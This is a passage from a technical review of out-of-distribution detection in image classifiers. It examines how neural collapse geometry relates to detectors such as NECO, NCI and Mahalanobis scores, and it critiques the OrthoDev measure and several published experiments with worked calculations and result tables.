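A wider principal subspace partly answers this objection. With $d = C-1$, the residual contains all the within-class variation outside the class-mean subspace. Increasing $d$ moves the highest-variance directions into the principal subspace and leaves the lower-variance ones in the residual. This approximates the Mahalanobis score, with weights of 0 and 1 in place of the gradual weights $1/\lambda_i$. The drawback is that unusual deviations along the moved directions then count as familiar.

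Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested projections that fit a separate subspace around each class mean. Variation typical of one class then counts as familiar for that class, but not automatically for the others.

All of this is compatible with unfamiliar features having larger residuals. *MaRS* can weight such deviations only if they are present. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that, after rescaling to length 1, OOD features tended to have longer residuals than ID features in both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. When a feature has length 1, the length of its residual equals the residual's length divided by the feature's length. NECO ranks inputs by this ratio, apart from differences in the choice of subspace and origin.

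### Classifiers trained on one narrow domain

Detectors that use the residual depend on the network to produce different residuals for unfamiliar inputs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that these differences shrink when all the training images come from a single domain, such as tissue slides or photographs from one type of satellite. In CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-1K, background, texture and lighting partly predict the class, so representing them helps the network classify. Tissue slides have the same general appearance in every class, so the features that distinguish slides from other photographs do not help to separate one tissue from another, and training tends to discard them.

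A linear model makes the argument precise. Let the label be $y = \pm 1$, let the input be $x = y a + s$, where $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is unrelated to the label, and let the feature be $h = Ax$. The training loss includes a penalty on the squared entries of $A$. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ raises this penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best solution sets it to zero. (This assumes that the noise in those directions cannot help to cancel noise along $a$.) If an OOD input then differs from a training image by a shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, its feature is

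$$A(x + \delta) = Ax.$$

No detector that uses this feature can find the difference. Deep networks are not linear, so this illustrates the mechanism but does not prove that it operates in them.

Yang, Kar and colleagues call the effect domain-sensitivity collapse. They tested for it in eight datasets, including satellite images, food photographs and yoga poses, using a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature dimensions. They measured how many directions the features use by the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$:

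$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \ln \hat\lambda_i\Big).$$

If the variance divides equally among $k$ directions, the effective rank is $k$. Exact collapse with $C$ equally large classes therefore gives $C-1$. Some measured values were close to this. A network trained on six types of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2, and one trained on 67 kinds of food had 65.3. Differences within classes made up 0.9% and 2.0% of the total variance in these two networks. Networks trained on five types of rock and six types of waste had much higher effective ranks, 307.9 and 79.0.

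A low rank can be misleading by itself. The yoga network had an effective rank of 4.5 for four classes, yet 65% of its variance lay within classes. Its features occupied few directions but were not tightly clustered around their class means.

Yang, Kar and colleagues prove that familiar and unfamiliar inputs have close distributions of KNN scores when the features of both have little energy outside the class subspace and lie close together inside it. They prove a similar result for the MSP and energy scores. But distributions that are close on an absolute scale can still allow good detection. If all familiar residuals have length 0.001 and all unfamiliar ones 0.01, the two distributions are very close, yet a score based on the residual separates them perfectly.

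Their measurements suggest that some of this small signal survives. OOD inputs had more energy outside the class subspace than ID inputs in 28 of 30 training splits of the six low-rank datasets, and in all ten splits of the rock and waste datasets. The direction of the difference agrees with the first view even where features have nearly collapsed. But on their ResNet-50s, energy had an average FPR95 of 52.69% on images from different domains, such as digits, house numbers and ordinary photographs. With OOD as the positive class, catching 95% of those images would therefore require flagging more than half of the familiar ones.

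### Teaching the network to keep what classification discards

Yang, Kar and colleagues propose to change the training rather than the score. Their method, teacher-guided training, uses a second network, DINOv2, which learned from a broad range of images without class labels. For each training image, they take DINOv2's feature $u$ and subtract its global mean $\mu_u$. They then remove the part in the span of DINOv2's centred class means with the projection $P_{\text{cls}}$, which leaves

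$$u_{\text{dom}} = (I - P_{\text{cls}})(u - \mu_u).$$

A small auxiliary network $g$ must predict the direction of this vector from the classifier's own feature. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a term for this prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \big(1 - \cos(g(h), u_{\text{dom}})\big).$$

The classifier can lower the second term only if its features keep information that the class labels do not require. Only training uses DINOv2 and the auxiliary network, so they do not slow the classifier at inference. With $\lambda = 1$, the average effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 for colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 for yoga.

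The table shows the average FPR95 of the ResNet-50s in percent. "Other domains" are images unlike any in the training set, and "held-out classes" are images from the same domain whose classes were absent in training.

| Score | Other domains, standard | Other domains, teacher-guided | Held-out classes, standard | Held-out classes, teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 52.69 | 41.73 | 73.92 | 67.48 |
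| NCI | 44.77 | 28.14 | 76.48 | 71.26 |
| KNN | 34.98 | 22.71 | 70.28 | 68.39 |
| ViM | 26.43 | 15.65 | 70.12 | 60.68 |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 13.94 | 70.12 | 59.07 |

All five scores improved in both settings, and NCI gained the most on other domains. Classification accuracy changed little on some datasets, but it rose by 7.7 points for rocks and fell by 4.1 points for yoga poses. The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the detector. On satellite images, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.5 lowered NCI's FPR95 on other domains from 14.23% to 7.48% but raised energy's from 10.31% to 23.08%.

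Most of the benefit is in detecting changes of domain. Held-out classes remain very hard to detect, and even the best combination in the table wrongly flags 59% of familiar images. A Mahalanobis score on DINOv2's own features had an FPR95 of 1.09% on other domains but 81.21% on held-out classes. Evidence that separates a tissue slide from a street scene may contain almost no information about whether a type of tissue is new.

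The gains were smaller when the classifier began as a copy of DINOv2. Energy's FPR95 on other domains fell from 47.73% to 38.92%, but ViM's fell only from 22.60% to 22.21%. Yang, Kar and colleagues suggest that a teacher identical to the starting network provides little new information. They also note that fine-tuning on a single domain reduces the effective rank even when the network starts with DINOv2's rich features.

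### Incomplete collapse explains only part of the objection

Much of the evidence for the third view depends on the fact that trained networks only approach complete collapse. Under complete collapse, centred familiar features would have no residual, so *MaRS* would have no varied residual directions to weight. The spread within classes that masks residuals in KNN would also be absent, and CORE's signatures would be the same for every class. The results for the third view show that trained networks retain evidence that an idealised description leaves out, but they do not refute the geometry behind NECO and NCI.

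The results also tend to support the claim that unfamiliar inputs have larger residuals, but they call into question whether relative length is the best way to use the residual. NECO's simplicity may be worth some loss of evidence, but the loss may be large, since NECO scored 75.0% on Peng and colleagues' ImageNet-1K test, well below KNN's 83.9%.

Networks trained on one domain are a harder case for NCI. In five of the eight datasets, differences within classes made up less than 8% of the variance, so the training features lay close to their class means. Incomplete collapse of those features can hardly explain poor detection there. NCI did much worse than a Mahalanobis score on images from other domains. For satellite images, NCI's FPR95 was 57.03%, compared with 13.69% for the Mahalanobis score. The corresponding figures were 38.59% and 6.34% for clothing, and 35.73% and 3.65% for kidney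 tissue.

A likely reason is that the unfamiliar features also moved close to the class directions. Their residuals were still larger than those of familiar images, but too small relative to the whole feature to change NCI's cosine much. The Mahalanobis score can still use these residuals because it divides by the small variance of familiar features. Yang, Kar and colleagues did not report how closely the weight vectors matched the class means, so a failure of NC3 could also have contributed.

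## Do unfamiliar inputs really lie at right angles to the class means?

The subspace view rests on NC5, the claim that the mean feature of an OOD dataset becomes orthogonal to every class mean during training. NECO could still work if NC5 were false, because a detector only has to rank inputs, but the explanation of why it works would then fail. Ben Ammar and colleagues tested the claim with a measure they call OrthoDev, the average absolute cosine between the class means and the mean OOD feature $m$:

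$$\text{OrthoDev} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_c \left| \frac{\langle \mu_c, m \rangle}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|m\|} \right|.$$

It equals 0 when $m$ is orthogonal to every class mean, so NC5 predicts that it falls towards 0.

### OrthoDev during training

Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a ViT-B for 6,000 steps on CIFAR-10. They computed OrthoDev on checkpoints saved at regular intervals, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the OOD datasets, and repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100 as the training set. In every case OrthoDev settled at a low value, which was much lower for ViT-B than for ResNet-18. They suggest this difference may explain why NECO works better on ViT-B.

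On ImageNet-1K they tracked only a ViT-B. Its OrthoDev for the worst OOD dataset was already about 0.2 when fine-tuning began, and it decreased slightly during fine-tuning. They attribute the low starting value to pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset with about 21,000 classes.

Pretraining makes the ViT-B results harder to interpret. ImageNet-21K and CIFAR-100 both contain flowers, furniture and wild animals, so the network had probably learned to recognise many of the "unfamiliar" classes. To check the effect of pretraining, Ben Ammar and colleagues also trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 from scratch. This network's OrthoDev was slightly higher than the pretrained one's. It labelled only 72.07% of images correctly, yet it separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 95.96%. Their ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 95.46% but an AUROC of only 86.61% on the same task. Such good detection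 of similar but unfamiliar images is surprising in a network that mislabels more than a quarter of familiar ones, and the result needs replication.

### An orthogonal mean does not make its inputs orthogonal

OrthoDev uses only the mean OOD feature, but a detector scores each input separately. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that a NECO score of 0 for the mean does not imply a score of 0 for each input.

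The gap can be as wide as possible. Suppose that the class means of the toy classifier have length 4, and that three unfamiliar inputs have the features

$$(4,\ 0,\ 0.1), \qquad (-2,\ 3.46,\ 0.1), \qquad (-2,\ -3.46,\ 0.1).$$

Each of the three unfamiliar inputs lies within 1.5° of a class mean and has a NECO ratio of 0.9997, so NECO would accept all of them as familiar. But their mean is $(0, 0, 0.1)$, which is orthogonal to every class mean. OrthoDev is therefore 0, and NC5 holds exactly, even though NECO detects none of these inputs.

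A general formula shows what the mean leaves out. Let the columns of $P$ be an orthonormal basis of the class-mean subspace, and let $\Sigma_{\text{OOD}}$ be the covariance of the OOD features around $m$. The average squared length of the OOD features inside the subspace is

$$\operatorname{avg} \|P^\top h\|^2 = \|P^\top m\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(P^\top \Sigma_{\text{OOD}} P\big).$$

Under NC5, the first term goes to zero. The second term measures how widely the OOD features spread within the subspace, and NC5 does not constrain it. In the toy example, the first term is 0 and the second is 16, the squared length of a class mean.

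### How low an OrthoDev counts as low

Ben Ammar and colleagues do not say what OrthoDev would be if unfamiliar inputs were undetectable, but it is easy to calculate. Suppose that the uncentred class means are orthogonal and have equal length $a$, as the theory predicts for classifiers without biases. If the OOD features land exactly on the class means, spread evenly over the classes, then $m$ is the global mean $\mu_G$, which has length $a/\sqrt{C}$. Its inner product with each class mean is $a^2/C$, so

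$$\cos(\mu_c, m) = \frac{a^2/C}{a \cdot a/\sqrt{C}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}.$$

If all the features land on a single class mean, OrthoDev is even lower, at $1/C$, because their cosine is 1 with that mean and 0 with all the others.

Features that NECO could detect perfectly can produce the same number. Suppose that every OOD feature lies at $\mu_G + \delta$, where $\delta$ is perpendicular to all the class means and has length $r$, the distance from the global mean to each class mean. These features are at right angles to the class-mean subspace when measured from $\mu_G$, but when measured from the origin they share the component $\mu_G$ with every class mean, so each cosine is $\|\mu_G\|^2/(\|\mu_G\|^2 + r^2) = 1/C$.

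| Position of the OOD features | NECO ratio of each input, measured from $\mu_G$ | OrthoDev, 10 classes | OrthoDev, 100 classes | OrthoDev, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over all class means | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| All on one class mean | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| All at one point outside the subspace | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The last two rows have the same OrthoDev, although the inputs in one are undetectable and a centred NECO ratio would perfectly separate those in the other. Averaging over classes also hides a violation of NC5, which requires every cosine to vanish. The largest cosine would show the violation, since it is 1 in the second row and $1/C$ in the third.

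Small cosines also arise by chance. A random direction in $D$ dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi D)}$ with any fixed vector, which is 0.035 for a ResNet-18 and 0.018 for a ResNet-50. An OrthoDev of this size can therefore occur without any special effect of training. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a random direction would have a higher OrthoDev than features that all lie on one class mean.

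OrthoDev does put some limits on the position of $m$. With orthogonal class means, the cosines are the coordinates of the unit vector along $m$ within their span. If OrthoDev is $\varepsilon$ and $s$ is the share of the length of $m$ inside that span, then

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon \;\le\; s \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon.$$

With ten classes, an OrthoDev of 0.05 implies that $s$ is between 0.16 and 0.5, so the mean lies mostly outside the span. With 100 classes, the same value implies that $s$ is at least 0.5. A small OrthoDev is easier to obtain when there are more classes, and is therefore less informative.

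The starting value of 0.2 on ImageNet-1K, which Ben Ammar and colleagues call very low, is high by this standard. If 1,000 class means were spread evenly over ViT-B's 768 dimensions, no vector's average absolute cosine with them could exceed $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. A value of 0.2 is possible only if the class means share some common direction and the OOD mean has a large component along it. The slight decrease during fine-tuning therefore started quite far from orthogonality.

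### Why the curve falls anyway

A falling curve might seem better evidence than a low final value. But OrthoDev would also fall if unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over the class means throughout training. The mean OOD feature would then always be $\mu_G$, and if $\mu_G$ is orthogonal to the class-mean subspace,

$$\text{OrthoDev} = \frac{\|\mu_G\|}{\sqrt{\|\mu_G\|^2 + r^2}}.$$

Early in training, a ResNet gives all images similar features, so $r$ is small compared with $\|\mu_G\|$ and OrthoDev is close to 1. As the classes separate, $r$ grows and OrthoDev falls towards $1/\sqrt{C}$. The decrease would come entirely from the class means moving apart, with no change in how detectable the unfamiliar inputs are.

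The same formula gives another possible explanation for the gap between ViT-B and ResNet-18. The global mean is long in ResNets and short in ViT-B, and a long global mean gives nearly every feature a positive cosine with every class mean. OrthoDev can therefore be lower in a ViT-B even if its unfamiliar features are no better separated. Measuring angles from $\mu_G$ would remove this difference and match the geometry of the simplex.

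### Treating the OOD data as one more class

Ben Ammar and colleagues support their hypothesis that the OOD features behave like one more class with two further measurements.

For the first, they treated the OOD dataset as an extra class and measured how far the cosines between all pairs of centred class means deviate from those of a simplex. The average deviation settled below 0.10 in every case, which they take as a sign that the angles remain equal when the OOD cluster is included.

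But an average over all pairs depends very little on one extra class. With ten ID classes there are 55 pairs, and only 10 of them involve the OOD data. Suppose that the ID means form an exact simplex and that all angles are measured from the ID global mean. Let $a_c$ be the cosine between the centred OOD mean and class $c$. The target for each $a_c$ is $-1/C$. Since the $a_c$ sum to zero and their squares sum to at most $C/(C-1)$,

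$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \Big|a_c + \frac{1}{C}\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{C-1} + \frac{1}{C^2}},$$

which is 0.35 for ten classes. Averaged with the 45 pairs of ID classes, which deviate by only 0.01 each, the total is at most about 0.07. The measure therefore stays below 0.10 wherever the OOD mean lies, even if it points straight at a class mean. With 100 classes, the OOD data account for only 2% of the pairs and add at most 0.002. The measurements agree with this calculation, because adding the OOD class raised the average noticeably only when CIFAR-10 was the training set.

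The other measurement applies the usual measure of NC1, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread, to the OOD data, using the OOD dataset's own labels. The ratio fell towards zero for ID data, but for OOD data it grew or settled at a higher value. Ben Ammar and colleagues read this as evidence that the OOD classes merge into a single cluster.

A high ratio shows that the OOD classes overlap, but not where they overlap. If a CIFAR-100 network scattered the images of each SVHN digit evenly over its 100 class means, all ten digits would have almost the same mean. The spread between digits would be almost zero, so the ratio would be very high. Features that can't be detected as OOD would therefore also pass this test.

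The ratio was lower when a network trained on CIFAR-100 received images from CIFAR-10. The two datasets have no class in common, so this cannot be because CIFAR-100 contains all the classes of CIFAR-10, as Ben Ammar and colleagues say. CIFAR-100 has wolves and leopards, for example, but no dogs or cats. Galanti and colleagues' explanation of transfer learning may fit better. They argue that a network trained on many classes also forms separate clusters for new ones. If so, the features of the CIFAR-10 images do not form a single extra class.

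### Measuring individual inputs

A proper test would compute, for each OOD input, the share of its centred feature's squared length that lies inside the class-mean subspace. It would then compare the distribution of these shares with that of new ID images, using the average share for a random direction, $(C-1)/D$, as a reference. Kim and Yoon's comparison of average squared shares comes close to this test, but it shows only that the two groups differ, not that unfamiliar features are close to orthogonal to the class means.

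Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured the angles more directly in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They wanted to train networks to separate ID from OOD features, so they first recorded how well ordinary training separates them, averaging over individual inputs.

| Measurement after ordinary training | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the class mean | 0.94 | 0.81 |
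| Cosine with the predicted class's weight vector | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Reconstruction error from the span of the weight vectors | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Unfamiliar features were further from the class directions than familiar ones on every measure, but they were not close to orthogonal. Cosines of 0.81 and 0.47 correspond to angles of 36° and 62°. The first cosine is probably higher because the class means still contain the global mean, which all features share.

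These cosines involve one class per input, so they are not comparable with OrthoDev, but they show how an average over classes can mislead. Suppose a network has ten orthogonal class means, and an unfamiliar feature has a cosine of 0.81 with one of them, which puts it only 36° from that mean. The squares of all ten cosines sum to at most 1, so the average absolute cosine must lie between 0.08 and 0.26. With 100 orthogonal class means, it would lie between 0.008 and 0.07. Either average could wrongly suggest that the feature is nearly orthogonal to every class mean.

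The reconstruction error is closer to the NECO ratio because it measures the part of a feature outside the span of the weight vectors. Wu and colleagues do not state whether the error is a length or a squared length. For features scaled to length 1 with an error of 0.32, about 90% of the squared length would be inside the span if the error is a length, and 68% if it is a squared length.

What this implies depends on the training dataset, which is not given in the tables. The paper's main CIFAR network, a WideResNet-40-2, has 128 feature dimensions. If it had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the weight vectors would span at most ten of those dimensions, and a random feature would have less than 8% of its squared length in their span. The unfamiliar features would then lie mostly inside the span, contrary to the first view. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a random feature would have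 78% of its squared length in the span, and the result would be unremarkable.

### Training unfamiliar features to be orthogonal

Wu and colleagues treat orthogonality as something to train for. They fine-tune the network with auxiliary outlier images and add a separation loss. For an outlier with feature $z$, scaled to length 1, and weight vectors $w_c$, also scaled to length 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_c |z^\top w_c|.$$

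This is OrthoDev with two changes. It applies to each outlier instead of to their mean, and it uses the weight vectors instead of the class means. The first change removes OrthoDev's main weakness, since inputs on different class means can no longer cancel one another.

The baseline is outlier exposure, an older method that fine-tunes the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes for the auxiliary outliers. Adding the separation loss and a loss that pulls ID features towards their weight vectors changed the geometry as intended. For OOD images from datasets the network had not seen, the average cosine with the predicted class's weight vector fell from 0.47 under ordinary training to $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The reconstruction error rose from 0.32 to 0.86 for these images and from 0.19 to 0.43 for ID images.

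Much of this change doesn't depend on the new loss. The gap in reconstruction error between OOD and ID features was 0.13 after ordinary training, 0.42 after outlier exposure alone, and 0.43 with the added losses. Outlier exposure acts only on the outputs, but it trains the network to give outliers equal class probabilities, which require equal logits. A feature with equal logits, measured from the point $o$ where all logits are zero, is orthogonal to every difference between two weight vectors, and under collapse these differences span the class-mean subspace. Outlier exposure thus trains the network to produce something close to the arrangement that NC5 describes. The separation loss had more effect on the cosine, where the gap between ID and OOD features grew from 0.47 to 0.75.

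The added losses improved detection more when the feature space had more dimensions relative to the number of classes. On ImageNet-1K, they lowered the average FPR95 of a ResNet-50 from 59.66% to 56.73%, but that of a ViT-B only from 57.51% to 56.88%. The ViT-B has 1,000 weight vectors in 768 dimensions, so there may be no direction orthogonal to all of them. Wu and colleagues found a similar limit on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a smaller WideResNet that had 64 feature dimensions. The losses improved its FPR95 by about two points and its AUROC only from 89.04% to 89.09%. With the larger WideResNet, they improved FPR95 by eight points.

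The detection score is the MSP plus the average absolute cosine $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c |z^\top w_c|$. In an exact simplex, this added term is only $2/C$ even for a perfect ID feature, because the cosine is 1 with the feature's own class and $-1/(C-1)$ with each of the others. The term is therefore 0.2 for ten classes and 0.02 for 100, while the MSP can approach 1, so it is unsurprising that the combined score did only slightly better than the MSP alone.

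### Softmax temperature, OrthoDev and NECO

If neural collapse pushes unfamiliar features out of the class-mean subspace, networks with stronger collapse should detect unfamiliar inputs better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that measures of collapse correlate with the ranking of detectors, but a correlation across networks does not show that collapse causes better detection. Experiments that change how networks are trained are more informative, as long as they do not change too much else.

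Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, varied the softmax temperature $T$, which divides all the logits before the softmax. They report that OrthoDev rarely converges to zero in ordinary training. Raising the temperature lowered OrthoDev.

They explain the effect of temperature as follows.

1. A high temperature shrinks the logits that enter the softmax, so at first all classes receive nearly equal probabilities.
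2. The network can reduce its loss only by making the logits much larger.
3. It does so mainly along a few directions, which become aligned from layer to layer. Each layer then amplifies what the previous one has already amplified.
4. These directions come to dominate the features, and the remaining directions contribute little.

The resulting network uses fewer dimensions than neural collapse predicts. Masarczyk and colleagues measured the rank of the logit matrix, which should be $C-1$ for a simplex. When the logits were small at the start of training, the rank fell from 99 to 59 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and from 947 to 128 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

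Such a network can still separate its classes. If points are spaced around a circle, each has a larger inner product with its own direction than with any other point's direction. A classifier could therefore arrange any number of class means around a circle in two dimensions, provided that its logit vectors have a large enough norm for the softmax to magnify the differences. Masarczyk and colleagues prove that a rank of two is enough, although trained networks have much higher rank.

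They expected these low-rank networks to have a lower OrthoDev and to work better with NECO. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 did have a lower OrthoDev at high temperature. The table gives NECO's AUROC in percent for standard training and for training with small initial logits.

| Network | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, small logits | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, small logits |
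|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.75 | 87.53 | 63.66 | 77.04 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.96 | 86.18 | 62.36 | 76.37 |
| ViT-B | 98.09 | 98.33 | 92.38 | 93.96 |

The ResNets show large gains of 10 to 14 points, and both directions are near-OOD tests. Part of the gain may reflect weak baselines. In Ben Ammar and colleagues' experiments, NECO reached 86.61% with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 70.26% with one trained on CIFAR-100, both under standard training. Small logits would improve on these results by about 1 point and 7 points, respectively.

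The results are also weak support for the idea that deeper neural collapse improves detection. The low-rank networks are further from a simplex than ordinary ones, and Masarczyk and colleagues stress that they satisfy the conditions of neural collapse only partially. Rank cannot fully explain the improvement either, because on CIFAR-10 the logit rank of a ResNet-18 was 9 with both kinds of training, but NECO improved by almost 10 points. Training with small initial logits might also have improved detection by changing MaxLogit, one of the two factors in the published NECO score. The table includes only NECO results, so it does not show whether the subspace ratio or MaxLogit improved.

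The same training made the features less useful for other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's features to recognise the classes of a new dataset, then compared the best layer with the last. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, the last layer's accuracy was 19% below the best layer's with standard training and 50% below it with small logits. Discarding information about unfamiliar classes may make them easier to separate from the familiar ones, but it makes the network worse at telling the unfamiliar classes apart from one another.

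### Normalised features and stronger collapse

Other studies report that collapse helps OOD detection. According to Ben Ammar and colleagues, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) found that rescaling features to length 1 during training (L2 normalisation) makes a network collapse sooner, and that collapsed networks detect OOD inputs better. Masarczyk and colleagues add that this improvement came with worse generalisation. They also cite Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), who improved OOD detection by adding a training term that forces collapse.

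L2 normalisation changes more than the degree of collapse. It prevents the network from making its logits larger by lengthening its features, so it may affect detection partly through the size of the logits, as temperature does. It also removes feature length as evidence of whether an input is familiar. Better detection after L2 normalisation could therefore come from greater collapse, from these other changes, or from both.

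### Tighter classes without better detection

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports the opposite result. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each training feature and the centre of its class, pushing the network directly towards NC1. The detector combined a Mahalanobis distance, the largest cosine with a class mean, and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Ray trained a small network on familiar images, random noise and 5,000 SVHN images, kept separate from the SVHN test images, to weight these three scores.

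| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 subset | AUROC, noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 93.40 | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
| Without CenterLoss | 93.11 | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |

The difference of 1.17 points in average AUROC comes from one training run with CenterLoss and one without. Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds, and its average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a mean of 93.37%. The run without CenterLoss scored higher than all five and was 1.7 standard deviations above their mean. This suggests that the effect is real, but Ray did not repeat the version without CenterLoss.

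Ray suggests that CenterLoss compresses the space between classes, leaving less room to detect inputs that fall there. This is hard to reconcile with the reported compactness measure, which rose from 2.5 to 7.5 with CenterLoss. One of the paper's figures indicates that this measure compares the distances between classes with the spread within them. If so, the classes moved further apart relative to their spread.

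Ray's other suggestion, that tight clusters make the covariance matrix unreliable, is more plausible. The detector adds $10^{-5}$ to the variance in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse. If the spread within classes accounts for 1% of the squared length of the normalised features, the average variance over 512 directions is only $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The added constant would then exceed the true variance in many directions, and the distance would no longer give extra weight to small but unusual deviations. CenterLoss could therefore harm a Mahalanobis detector without moving the unfamiliar features, so the result may not apply to NECO or NCI.

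Wu and colleagues tested a similar penalty and also examined the effect of training the unfamiliar features at the same time. Their clustering loss, $-z^\top w_y$, pulls each training feature towards the weight vector of its true class $y$. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five OOD datasets, for a WideResNet-40-2 fine-tuned with different combinations of losses.

| Losses added to cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
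|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.36 | 37.77 |
| Outlier exposure, clustering | 3.62 | 39.91 |
| Outlier exposure, separation | 2.65 | 33.30 |
| Outlier exposure, separation, clustering | 2.49 | 29.47 |

The clustering loss alone made detection slightly worse, by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, adding it to the separation loss improved detection by 3.8 points. The CIFAR-10 differences are too small to interpret without repeated runs.

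A plausible reason is that the clustering loss acts only on familiar images. It tightens their clusters, but it also strengthens the features that distinguish the known classes, and an unfamiliar image that shares those features can move towards a class direction too. The separation loss prevents this for inputs that resemble the auxiliary outliers, so the tighter clusters then help detection.

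## How much of the detection comes from the simplex?

NECO multiplies its subspace ratio by the largest logit, and NCI adds the length of the feature to its measure of direction. The largest logit alone, a score called MaxLogit, detects unfamiliar inputs without relying on neural collapse, and on some networks so does feature length. A high AUROC for NECO or NCI is therefore weak evidence that the geometry is responsible. Both papers include ablations, which remove one part of a score and measure how much detection worsens, and these help separate the contribution of the geometric part from the rest.

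### NECO with and without the largest logit

Ben Ammar and colleagues tested the ratio alone on four networks that classify ImageNet-1K. The OOD images came from ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist and two collections of scene photographs, SUN and Places365. One of the networks, DeiT, is a vision transformer that was trained partly by distillation, which means learning to imitate another network's outputs. The table gives percentages averaged over the five OOD sets.

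| Network | AUROC, ratio alone | AUROC, MaxLogit alone | AUROC, product | FPR95, ratio alone | FPR95, MaxLogit alone | FPR95, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 91.51 | 92.99 | 94.05 | 33.77 | 33.13 | 27.51 |
| SwinV2-B | 78.31 | 76.75 | 80.56 | 62.38 | 67.18 | 59.19 |
| DeiT-B | 60.10 | 75.86 | 77.44 | 88.76 | 67.52 | 63.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.85 | 69.54 | 78.89 | 84.83 | 78.15 | 71.36 |

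The product of MaxLogit and the ratio beat either one alone on every network. Compared with MaxLogit alone, the product raised the AUROC by 1.1 points on ViT-B, 1.6 on DeiT, 3.8 on SwinV2 and 9.4 on ResNet-50, and lowered the FPR95 by 3.6 to 8.0 points. Compared with the ratio alone, it raised the AUROC by 2.3 to 17.3 points. The ratio alone beat MaxLogit alone on both metrics only on SwinV2.

On ResNet-50, the ratio and MaxLogit did better on different kinds of image. On ImageNet-O, the ratio reached 71.01%, while MaxLogit was close to guessing at 51.19%. On SUN, MaxLogit reached 74.05% and the ratio only 60.42%. Scene photographs contain many of the objects in ImageNet's classes, so their features may lie largely inside the subspace. Multiplying the ratio by MaxLogit can also make detection worse. On ViT-B with iNaturalist, it raised the FPR95 from 1.47% to 3.26%.

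The 9.4-point gain on ResNet-50 probably overstates the ratio's value, because that network's logits are unusually poor detectors. Energy scored 49.48% on it, 20 points below MaxLogit, whereas the average AUROCs of the two scores differed by at most 1.2 points on the five networks that Yang, Kim and Bahk tested. A large gap can arise when the largest logits are only a few units, because energy can exceed MaxLogit by up to $\log C$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes and can dominate the score. The ResNet-50 in the NCI paper is more typical. Liu and Qin report 84.04% for energy and 85.93% for NECO on its five OpenOOD test sets. MaxLogit's near and far averages, given earlier, work out to 84.33% over the same sets, so the ratio added 1.6 points there.

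Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute the benefit of MaxLogit to the size of the feature space, since ViT-B has too few dimensions for an exact simplex. Kim and Yoon use the same limit to explain why their variance term separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs less well on ViT-B. The ablation does not fit this explanation. ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature dimensions, more than enough for the simplex, but MaxLogit added 7.0 points to the ratio on ResNet-50 and only 2.5 on ViT-B. DeiT has the same 768 dimensions as ViT-B and gained 17.3 points. Distillation may hinder collapse in DeiT, as Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest, but they did not measure collapse in that network.

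The name NECO also refers to two scores. Liu and Qin include the MaxLogit factor in their definition, whereas Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier define the score as the ratio and treat the factor as an optional calibration. The two versions differ by 17 points on DeiT, so a published "NECO" result is hard to interpret unless we know which version it uses.

### Why a product can hide the ratio

Write $r$ for the ratio and $z$ for the largest logit. Since

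$$\ln (r z) = \ln r + \ln z,$$

the factor with the larger relative variation has more influence on the ranking. If the largest logits of two inputs are 10 and 12, the ratios must differ by more than a factor of 1.2 to reverse their order.

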